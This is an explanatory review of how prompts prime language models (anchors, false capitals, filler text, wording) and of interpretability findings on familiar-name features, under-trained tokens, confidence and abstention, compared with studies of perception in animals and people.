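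Idioms provide better evidence of undue influence. In one prompt, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and a day later she stays at home because she has hurt part of her body. GPT-4o completed the sentence with "ankle". The idiom is about nerves, so it gives no reason to expect an injury to her feet or ankles. This one completion doesn't prove that the idiom influenced the model, since ankles are easy to hurt, but comparing many such prompts with control prompts can detect a tendency.

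Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning may reward specific, colourful answers over generic ones, though they did not test this. If they are right, the leakage comes at least partly from a preference for interesting text, and training frequency explains only which associations are available.

### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in people in 1974. For example, a person who has just read the number 900 may give a higher estimate of a building's height than a person who has just read 100, even if both know the numbers are random.

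*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open models by measuring how different anchors changed the probabilities of the possible answers. Most effects were in the expected direction, but their size varied greatly between models. The study included new questions as well as established ones, because a model that had memorized famous anchoring questions could reproduce the published results without being influenced by the anchor.

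Whether a model resists an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises a finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026) that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

We would expect this if an anchor adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds. An increase of 2 would raise a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 0.1% only to about 0.7%. The same increase therefore changes an uncertain answer far more often than a confident one, whether or not the confident answer is right. This also suggests that rare facts should be especially open to priming, because models tend to be less confident about them. The anchoring studies did not test this directly, but experiments on capital cities come close to doing so.

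### A false capital in the prompt

If a prompt reads "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", a model can give the answer it memorized, Warsaw, or the one in the prompt, London. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote nearly 63,000 such prompts by combining 248 countries and territories with the capitals of others. They gave the prompts to GPT-2 models and to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and counted how often each name occurred in the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained.

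The models gave the memorized answer more often for countries that were common in the Pile. Larger models also gave it more often overall, with the increase appearing first for the most common countries. These results fit the idea that frequent facts have a stronger prior, which the statement in the prompt has to overcome. Yu and colleagues also identified parts of the network that promote either the memorized answer or the one in the prompt.

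More surprisingly, the models were less likely to repeat a common city such as Beijing than a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. If only the prior probability of the output mattered, the common name should have had the advantage, as common words did in the cipher experiments. This may be because models strongly associate Beijing with China, which conflicts with the claim that Beijing is the capital of Poland. Palikir has weaker associations, which would interfere less with the new claim. The inverse frequency effect runs in the same direction but may have a different cause.

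Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used each country's frequency in a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia text as a proxy for its frequency in the training data. They counted a model as supporting the frequency effect if both the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the rate of memorized answers was at least 0.3, and that rate was at least five percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth.

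Seventeen models met both conditions, and seven others gave weak support. The table shows how often some of the models gave the memorized answer.

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |
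| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-14B is a weak counterexample. It hardly ever gave the memorized answer, even for the most common countries, so there was little room for frequency to make a difference. The base version of Qwen3-14B is more informative because it gave the memorized answer in 21–32% of cases in every frequency decile and still showed no relationship with frequency.

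Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare countries well enough for frequency to stop mattering. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion, 120 times as many. But the smaller Qwen3 base models were reportedly trained on the same amount of text, and all four with 0.6 to 8 billion weights showed a clear frequency effect. If the explanation is right, frequency must stop mattering only when both the model and the amount of training text are large. Their other explanation is that their frequency estimates don't match Qwen3's training text. That is harder to reconcile with the strong effects in the smaller Qwen3 models, which were presumably trained on similar text.

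Post-training also changed how often models gave the memorized answer, but the direction varied between model families. On capitals, the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave the memorized answer an average of 41 percentage points more often than their base versions, while post-training lowered the rate by 10 points for Qwen3. Training frequency alone is therefore not enough to predict how often a model will give the memorized answer.

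### When following the prompt is correct

The right answer to the question about Poland depends on the context. If the question belongs to a novel or a logic exercise, the model should answer "London". If someone has slipped a false statement into a document to mislead the model, it should answer "Warsaw". Facts also change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 and Spain won in 2026 by beating Argentina in the final. A model trained before the 2026 final should accept a prompt that reports the result.

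Bayes' rule helps to separate these cases. A statement in a prompt is evidence, and its weight depends on how much more likely someone would be to write it if it were true than if it were false. A sports result from last week should outweigh an older memory. An unexplained claim that London is the capital of Poland should carry much less weight, because capitals rarely change and London is the capital of the United Kingdom.

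A frequency effect can therefore be reasonable. Someone who has read about Warsaw thousands of times has good reason to doubt a prompt that gives London as Poland's capital, but might sensibly defer to the prompt about a small territory whose capital they have seen only once. If the instructions are to answer only from the supplied document, however, a frequency effect is an error, because the model should give London for Poland as readily as it gives the document's answer for any other country. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Fouilhé and colleagues included such an instruction in the prompts described here, so their results on frequency don't show that the models were wrong to prefer one source.

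For the same reason, a model that follows the statement about London is not in itself showing in-context priming, which happens when earlier words change the answer without giving a good reason to change it. To find priming, we have to keep the evidence the same and change something else in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Filler, repetition and wording

In one of several such changes, Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B then chose the city in the prompt in 93% of cases, up from 29%. The inserted text has no bearing on whether London is the capital of Poland, so this is a clear case of in-context priming. When the same text came before the false statement, the rate was only 41%, so the added length alone doesn't explain the increase.

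The effect did not carry over reliably to other model families. The same insertion made Qwen3-4B choose the city in the prompt 28 percentage points less often, and the base version of Ministral-3 3B 39 points less often. However, a fluent passage supporting the false claim increased acceptance of the claim in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Accepting the claim is easier to defend in that case, because the passage provides apparent evidence for it.

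Two further tests used only the Pythia models. In one, repeating the false statement word for word led models of every size to choose the city in the prompt in 85–97% of cases. An exact copy in the same prompt gives almost no extra reason to believe the claim, whereas a second source would give a good one.

The other test changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest model, with 160 million weights, preferred the named city to the real capital in 97% of cases, compared with 96% without the "not". The name's presence alone apparently determined its choice. For Pythia-12B, adding "not" reduced the rate from 51% to 9%, so the negation affected the larger model much more.

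The wording of the question had some of the largest effects. After the same false statement, the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to complete different versions of the question:

| Wording | Memorized answers |
|---|---|
| "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" | 0% |
| "The capital of Poland is" | 71% |
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | 95% |

The abstract of *Memory vs. Context?* gives the maximum effect of wording as 80 percentage points, but the results give 95. The 95-point figure is the range in Qwen3-14B's rate of memorized answers across five wordings. The 80-point figure apparently comes from a separate test of how often Pythia models chose the city in the prompt.

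Some of this effect isn't priming, because "of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, which is some reason to give the memorized one. It is much less obvious why changing a question to an unfinished sentence should raise the rate from 0% to 71%.

These results also weaken the conclusion about frequency, because the frequency test used only the question format. Qwen3-14B seemed not to use memorized answers in that format, but its responses to the other wordings show that it had memorized most of the capitals. With a wording that brings out memorized answers more often, a frequency effect might appear in the models where it seemed to vanish.

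These experiments all used plain text without the formatting that chat assistants normally receive, and none let the models reason before answering. Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge that this puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. The largest model they tested has 32 billion weights, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in current commercial assistants.

### Priming towards and away from a familiar pattern

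The altered cowboy riddle illustrates how the same mechanism could help or harm. Suppose a model is given only the riddle and assigns the trick answer, the horse, a probability of 73%, or log-odds of about 1.

Five famous riddles placed before the question may prime the model to look for a trick. If they raised the log-odds of the wrong answer by 2, its probability would rise to 95%. Five plain questions about hotel bookings may instead prime the model to do date arithmetic. If they lowered the log-odds by 2, the probability of the wrong answer would fall to 27%, and the model would usually be right. The numbers are invented, but they show how the preceding text could make a question with one fixed answer appear hard or easy.

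The second result would still be priming, because questions about hotels provide no information about the cowboy. It would also be fragile, because the hotel questions would have pushed the model towards a method that happens to suit this question. After the same hotel questions, the model might do worse on the original riddle, which needs the trick. A tester who asks many questions in one conversation should therefore vary their order, or start a new conversation for each, to avoid mistaking the effect of earlier questions for a memorized answer.

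In the cipher tests, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", which is an example of harmful priming. Earlier words in the prompt apparently led it to produce the rarer word, which a theory based only on training frequency would not predict.

### Where the human parallel fails

The word experiments on people mostly measure speed. In Meyer and Schvaneveldt's first experiment, the correct response was the same for "nurse" and "doctor" as for "nurse" and "butter", but people gave it faster when the words were associated. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however predictable the token is, so reaction time has no close equivalent. Researchers instead measure changes in probability, which can replace a right answer with a wrong one. An 85-millisecond advantage and a 67% leak rate are both evidence of association, but we can't compare their sizes.

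Structural priming is a better comparison because Bock's speakers and the language models both had a choice between two forms. People and models still respond to different features of the prime, though. Studies have found that nonsensical sentences prime people about as well as sensible ones. Sinclair and colleagues tested primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" and found that the priming effect in the large version of GPT-2 became negative for two of the four structures.

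Structural priming in people also lasts longer than the extra effect of a shared verb. According to *Structural Priming Treatment in Aphasia*, an influential study found that structural priming survives as many as eight intervening sentences, while the verb's effect starts to fade after two. More recent work suggests that the verb's effect lasts somewhat longer, and structural priming can persist for weeks. People normally carry such effects from one conversation to the next.

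A model can directly use every earlier word that is still in its context, the text it can process at once, but a word's influence may weaken as more text follows. In the large version of GPT-2, priming of sentences like "gave the boy the ball" dropped sharply when three short sentences followed the prime. In Pythia-2.8B, however, text about plant cells made an earlier statement more influential, so distance alone doesn't determine how strongly a prompt primes a model. After the conversation ends, it no longer affects the model unless the system saves the text or developers use it for further training.

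## What happens inside the network, and why errors come with confidence

When a model gives the familiar answer to an altered question, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the network failed to detect the change or detected it but gave it too little weight. They can investigate by reading and altering the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the answer. This requires access to the network, so most of this work uses small open models.

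### Finding and altering internal features

For each token in a prompt, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The network is a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adds something to every vector. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for each entry in its vocabulary, and the best matches get the highest probabilities.

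An internal feature is a direction in these activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of Texas. To separate these overlapping directions, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each activation vector x as

x ≈ a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + b.

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each a is that feature's strength on the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises both poor approximations and the use of many features at once, so almost all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the passages where a feature is strongest and label it with their interpretation.

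To test whether a feature affects the answer, they add a multiple of its direction to the activations,

x<sub>new</sub> = x + αd,

and let the model continue. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore seems to identify the state on the way to the capital, since a memorized sentence about Dallas would not change in this way.

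Lindsey and colleagues traced such steps in an approximate copy of the network, built from 30 million features, then checked them by intervening in the original. They got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of their prompts, and the cases they published are successes.

### Familiar names and the default tendency to decline

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to whether a model knows about a name. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse. The highest-scoring features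 were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name.

A small change to a name can change which of these features responds. In the 2-billion-weight model, the known-name feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These are hand-picked examples from one small model, but they show that a network can detect a changed detail in a familiar title.

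The researchers then tested whether the features influence the reply. Using 100 questions about unknown names, they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-weight model, which then declined almost every question. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent basketball player. These interventions were very strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations they changed, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

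Part of the effect involves attention heads in later layers, which normally retrieve facts from the last token of a name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was well known.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how it leads the model to answer or decline. In one example, they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name it doesn't recognise.

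1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the model answers "basketball". Batkin's name does not suppress them, so the model apologises and declines.

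When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

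The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Apparently, the model answered the question about the paper because it recognised Karpathy's name.

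If this explanation is right, an assistant should invent answers most often about moderately famous people, whose names it recognises but whose details it often lacks, and should usually decline to answer about the most obscure people. Neither study measured invented answers across a range of name frequencies, so this remains a prediction. A model can also recognise a name in several languages but recall the correct facts in only some of them. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

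### Where the memorized answer and the prompt's answer separate

A prompt that gives London as the capital of Poland sets up a competition between two answers, and researchers can follow it through the layers. They take the activation vector after each layer, treat it as if it came from the last one, and read off the probabilities of the next token. This technique is called the logit lens. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to calculate

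log p(London) − log p(Warsaw)

at every layer, and did the same for other countries, averaging over 500 prompts in each condition. In all the model families they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

The technique shows when a preference becomes detectable, but the first half of the network may still influence the choice. Early layers may hold the relevant information in a form that the final comparison can't detect. The technique also used only the first token of each city's name.

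Yu and colleagues had earlier looked for the attention heads that produce the preference. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B's 24 layers, they calculated how much its output raised the score of the prompt's city relative to the memorized one. A head in layer 15 mostly raised the memorized city's relative score, and a head in layer 19 mostly raised that of the prompt's city. When they reversed and scaled down the output of the layer 15 head, the model chose the prompt's city in 88% of nearly 63,000 cases and the memorized capital in 4%. It was harder to make the model choose the memorized answer.

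*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that whether a head acts as a "memory head" or a "context head" depends on the prompt, although these earlier results suggest that the two are separate. Li, Chen and Tong compared a single false sentence with a longer passage of invented evidence for the same claim. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads from a small Gemma model changed the probability of the answer given in the prompt.

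| Head removed | After one false sentence | After a longer false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With one false sentence, all four heads were holding back the prompt's answer. With the longer passage, two of them were supporting it. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer would normally count as a memory head. The reversal is the same under either label.)

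A head's weights are fixed, but its input comes from earlier layers, and a longer passage changes that input. For the same reason, the effects of removing several heads do not simply add up. After the longer passage, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong got better results by using only heads whose effect was consistent across types of prompt, and by recording those heads' outputs in one run, then adding scaled copies in a second.

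At least in these models, then, no single mechanism determines whether an answer comes from memory or from the prompt. This fits the finding that changing a question's wording can completely change which answer a model gives. It also makes errors harder to correct by adjusting a few attention heads, because an adjustment that helps with one kind of prompt may hurt with another.

### How frequency affects the way a model represents facts

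Training frequency also seems to affect how a network stores a fact. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between countries and their capitals. For some relations, one simple formula approximates most of what the network does to get from the subject to the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Here s is the activation vector for the subject, such as France, and o is the final vector, from which the model predicts "Paris". The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every country. To test the formula, the researchers used it to calculate how to edit one subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer. The share of edits that worked is a measure of how uniformly the model represents the relation.

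Across relations, the share of edits that worked correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and answer occurred together in the training text. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). On average, more than 90% of edits worked once a relation passed about 1,000 joint occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The researchers could follow the OLMo models through training, and relations that passed the threshold early also had this simple form early.

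A model can still recall some facts that fall below the threshold. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, although star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data. But only 44% of edits worked for this relation. The model may store rarer facts less uniformly, which is consistent with the account of recall as a signal in noise.

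### Under-trained tokens

An extreme case of a rare input is a token that the model has hardly ever seen. Such tokens can arise because developers usually build the tokenizer from a different collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the first collection gets its own token, even if it barely occurs in the second. Training then never gives the token's vector a useful value, so the network gets almost no information from the token when it appears.

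In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models replied strangely to a set of such tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the start. When a user asked ChatGPT what this token referred to, the model explained the verb "distribute", according to the forum thread *solidgoldmagikarp and other words that cause buggy behavior with chatgpt*. A contributor to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT reliably substituted "distribute", while the older text-davinci-002 reliably substituted "disperse".

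In *Adam Scherlis's Shortform*, Scherlis guesses that "distribute" happened to have the vector closest to the rare token's, though he had not measured the distances. Training normally keeps tokens' vectors apart, but doing so has little benefit for a token that almost never occurs. If the guess is right, this is an extreme case of pooling.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a systematic way to find these tokens. Land and Bartolo selected tokens whose vectors were unusually short or resembled those of tokens known to be unused, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They classed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% even in prompts that should have made it almost certain. In most models, 0.1–1% of the vocabulary met this test.

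Two models with essentially the same tokenizer provide good evidence about what causes under-trained tokens. Pythia 6.7B was trained on the Pile, the same text used to build its tokenizer, and the researchers confirmed only 14 under-trained tokens. OLMo 7B was trained on different text and had 178.

OpenAI seems to have fixed the original example in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the general problem persists. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the latter with extended reasoning off. The models had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one of these tests. This definition of a faulty token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, since a model can miscount the characters of a word it otherwise handles well. The paper also cites user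 reports of similar faults in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these reports are weaker evidence than its tests.

In one example, a model described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", which was a single token. When the word was written with a space in the middle, the model correctly described a library of icons. Tang and colleagues used this kind of difference to correct errors, replacing each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. This corrected 85% of the failing tokens on average without changing the model. The network could therefore handle most of these strings when they were written in tokens it had learned properly.

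### Token probability, stated confidence and tone

People may also judge a model's confidence by its tone, since a plain statement with no sign of doubt sounds sure, but tone is weaker evidence than token probability or stated certainty.

When a model lacks a fact, it can still give an answer that sounds confident but had a low probability. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation format, and it continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary text, the name of a sport nearly always follows such words, so naming one is a good prediction even for an unknown person. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 sports. Each sport then has a probability of only 5%, but the finished sentence sounds as certain as a statement that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

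A low token probability doesn't always indicate uncertainty about a fact, because a model may divide its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "12 March" and "March 12". Probability is also a poor guide to how often an answer occurred in the training text. When Merullo and colleagues estimated this frequency from the model's accuracy and the probability it gave the answer, their estimates were barely better than guessing the average. When they added their measures of how uniformly the model represents the relation, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count.

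Altered questions can produce errors with high token probabilities. The log-odds from the 2026 car-wash experiments correspond to these probabilities for "walk" at a distance of 10 metres:

| Model | Coffee shop (walking is right) | Car wash (walking is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.98% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 93.7% |

Both models gave the wrong answer a probability above 90%, and a user would see no difference in tone. These percentages compare only the two answer options, and the models might have answered differently if allowed to reason first.

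### What post-training changes

Pretraining rewards probabilities that match the proportions in the text, but rewarding correct answers can push a model's probabilities away from those proportions. Suppose answer A is right in 60% of cases that look alike and B in the other 40%. A calibrated model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it picks answers at random with those probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always answering A is right 60% of the time, so training that rewards only correct answers pushes the probability of A towards 100%. This may partly explain why GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before, although OpenAI's result does not isolate the cause.

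Post-training can also make a model more likely to say it doesn't know. Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for Batkin when continuing plain text but declined when answering as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues found the known-name and unknown-name features in the base Gemma 2 models, before any training to decline, and the same features affected refusals in the chat versions. Post-training apparently linked these existing features to refusal. It can therefore make a model's token probabilities less accurate while making its replies about unknown names more cautious.

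### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

A model may contain a signal of doubt and still answer wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2B, an early chat model, by comparing its activations just before correct and incorrect answers. They excluded questions the model declined to answer. The feature that best distinguished wrong answers from right ones was stronger before the wrong answer in about 73% of randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer, compared with 50% by chance. It also responded to text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

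The signal is real but far from reliable, and it was measured on simple questions about films, cities and songs. Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether it also appears before errors on altered riddles or everyday questions, where the wrong answer is familiar.

When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still favoured "yes". Strengthening the unknown-name feature on known names moved the answer towards "no", so the feature influences the model's answer, but too weakly to make it accurate.

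### What abstaining can achieve

The simplest way to use a model's uncertainty is to let it decline to answer when it is unsure. One method, which needs no access to the network, is to ask the question twice and have the model abstain if the answers differ. Kalai and colleagues tested this method on four reasoning models in February 2026. Subtracting each net score from the matching accuracy gives the error rate. Comparing the results with and without the check then gives the share of errors it removed and the share of correct answers it lost.

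| Model | Errors without check | Errors with check | Errors removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% | 8% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors and a much smaller share of the correct answers. It was less effective for Claude Opus 4.5, which more often gave the same wrong answer twice.

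Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers works best for finding errors when the model lacks the fact. A model that picks a birthday at random from 365 dates will give the same date twice only 0.3% of the time, so the comparison catches almost every error. But a model that gives a wrong familiar answer with a probability of 98% will repeat it in 96% of pairs, so the comparison misses nearly all of these errors, and asking more times would not help much.

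Developers could instead act on internal features, but the interventions so far are crude. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B stopped the model from inventing facts about obscure people, but also made it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. For altered questions, developers would need a signal that the prompt differs from the familiar version in a way that matters. The response to "20 Angry Men" shows that a network can detect such a difference in a title, but none of these experiments used that signal to correct an answer.

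## Comparison with feature detection and expectation in perception

Biologists studied which inputs make one part of a nervous system respond long before anyone looked for internal features in a language model. Psychologists found that people's expectations affect what they see. These two lines of research correspond roughly to two explanations of model errors. A detector that depends on only a few properties responds the same way to things that differ in other ways. Even when an observer has registered a detail, an expectation can outweigh it.

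### Detectors in frogs and cats

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. They looked for the stimulus that made each fibre most active, then worked out which aspect of it mattered by varying everything else. They found four types of fibre, which mostly responded to local patterns of light and dark rather than to brightness itself. One type responded best when a small dark object entered the fibre's part of the visual field and moved around in it, but did not respond when only the background moved.

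Both a fly and a black bead on a thread fit this description. The response doesn't depend on whether the object has wings or is edible, so a frog will snap at many small things that move like prey. This shortcut works because most small, dark, moving objects where frogs live are insects. If 95 of every 100 such objects near a pond are insects, a frog that strikes at all of them is right 95% of the time. An experimenter who presents only beads reduces this to zero without changing the frog.

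David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made similar recordings from the visual cortex of cats, starting in the late 1950s. Many cells there responded strongly to a bar or edge at one angle, and weakly or not at all when the researchers rotated it. A cell tuned to vertical edges responds to both a tree trunk and a door frame, so the cat needs the activity of many cells to tell the two apart.

Features in language models can also respond to inputs that their labels don't cover. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy seems to have come from this kind of false alarm. Lettvin and colleagues' method is a useful standard because researchers who label a feature only from the passages that activate it most strongly may miss the other things it responds to.

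### Expectation as a prior

A detector can give a false alarm without any expectation, since the frog's cells would respond to a bead just as strongly if flies were rare. Expectation matters when an input has several possible causes and the observer picks the most common one, in line with Bayes' rule.

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) used this idea to explain errors in how people see motion. Their ideal observer combines noisy measurements with a prior that favours slow speeds. In a simplified version with one direction of motion and bell-shaped curves for both the noise and the prior, the best estimate is

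estimated speed = v × τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where v is the measured speed, σ is the uncertainty of the measurement, and τ is the spread of the prior around zero. If v is 10 degrees per second, the estimate is 9 when σ is a third of τ, 5 when they are equal, and 2 when σ is twice τ.

Low contrast makes the measurement less certain, so faint patterns should seem to move more slowly than high-contrast ones, and they generally do. The theory also explains why a thin, faint rhombus moving horizontally can appear to move diagonally. A straight edge reveals only the motion at right angles to itself, so many combinations of speed and direction roughly fit what the eye registers, and the slowest of them is diagonal.

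Weiss and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that slow motion is more common. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli (2011) measured edge orientations in photographs of natural scenes and found more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones. They then asked people to compare the average tilt of two groups of small striped patches. When the tilts within a group varied a lot, which made the average uncertain, people's judgments shifted towards horizontal or vertical. The researchers used these shifts to calculate the prior each person seemed to be using, which closely matched the distribution in the photographs.

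This is the closest counterpart in perception to the studies that count facts in training data. It also gives more precise predictions, because the measured frequencies predict how the bias should change from one orientation to the next, while the counting studies mostly predict that common facts will be easier.

### When perception moves away from the common value

Perception can shift away from the common, expected value as well as towards it. For example, people can see a line slightly off vertical as more tilted than it is. Wei and Stocker (2015) explain such cases by assuming that the brain represents common values more finely than rare ones.

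A line might produce the internal signal for a tilt of 5 degrees, on a scale where one step from there covers 1 degree towards vertical but 2 degrees away from it. If the signal is off by one step in either direction, the true tilt is either 4 or 7 degrees. If the brain's scale is adapted to how often people encounter each tilt, each step covers an equal share of those lines, so the two tilts are equally likely. Their average is 5.5 degrees, so the line seems more tilted than the signal alone implies. If the uncertainty comes from the picture instead, as in the groups of varied patches, the error is about the same size in degrees on both sides, and the prior pulls the estimate towards vertical.

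This effect has no obvious counterpart in riddles, because the familiar answer to a riddle usually has no neighbours on a scale. It could occur in counting, where GPT-4 did better when the total was a common number. But accuracy alone can't distinguish attraction to a common number from repulsion. If there were 29 items, for example, attraction to 30 would make a model report 30, while repulsion from 30 would make it report 28.

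### Playing cards with the wrong colour

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, studied how people perceive familiar objects with one wrong detail. They showed 28 students five playing cards each, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for increasingly longer, up to one second, until the student identified it correctly twice in a row.

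On average, students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but after one second they still hadn't recognised about 10% of the trick cards. All but one of the 28 students reported a trick card as a normal one at least once. Some went by the shape and called a red six of spades an ordinary six of spades, while others went by the colour and called it the six of hearts. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

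Other reactions were more complicated than choosing the familiar answer. Half the students saw red spades or clubs as an intermediate colour, such as brown, purple or "black in red light". Trick cards confused sixteen students at exposures that were normally long enough for them to identify a card. Some sensed that something was wrong before they could say what, which sometimes led them to the right answer.

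Students recognised trick cards much faster once they had identified others. The threshold was 360 milliseconds when a trick card came first, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three. Earlier normal cards did not help (the threshold was 420 milliseconds), so practice with the equipment probably doesn't explain the improvement.

These thresholds don't fit the overall figure of 114 milliseconds if all these figures are ordinary averages. Every student had a first trick card, and at most half of the trick cards came after two or more others, so the overall average should be at least 190 milliseconds. Bruner and Postman may have used different kinds of average or left out some cards. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

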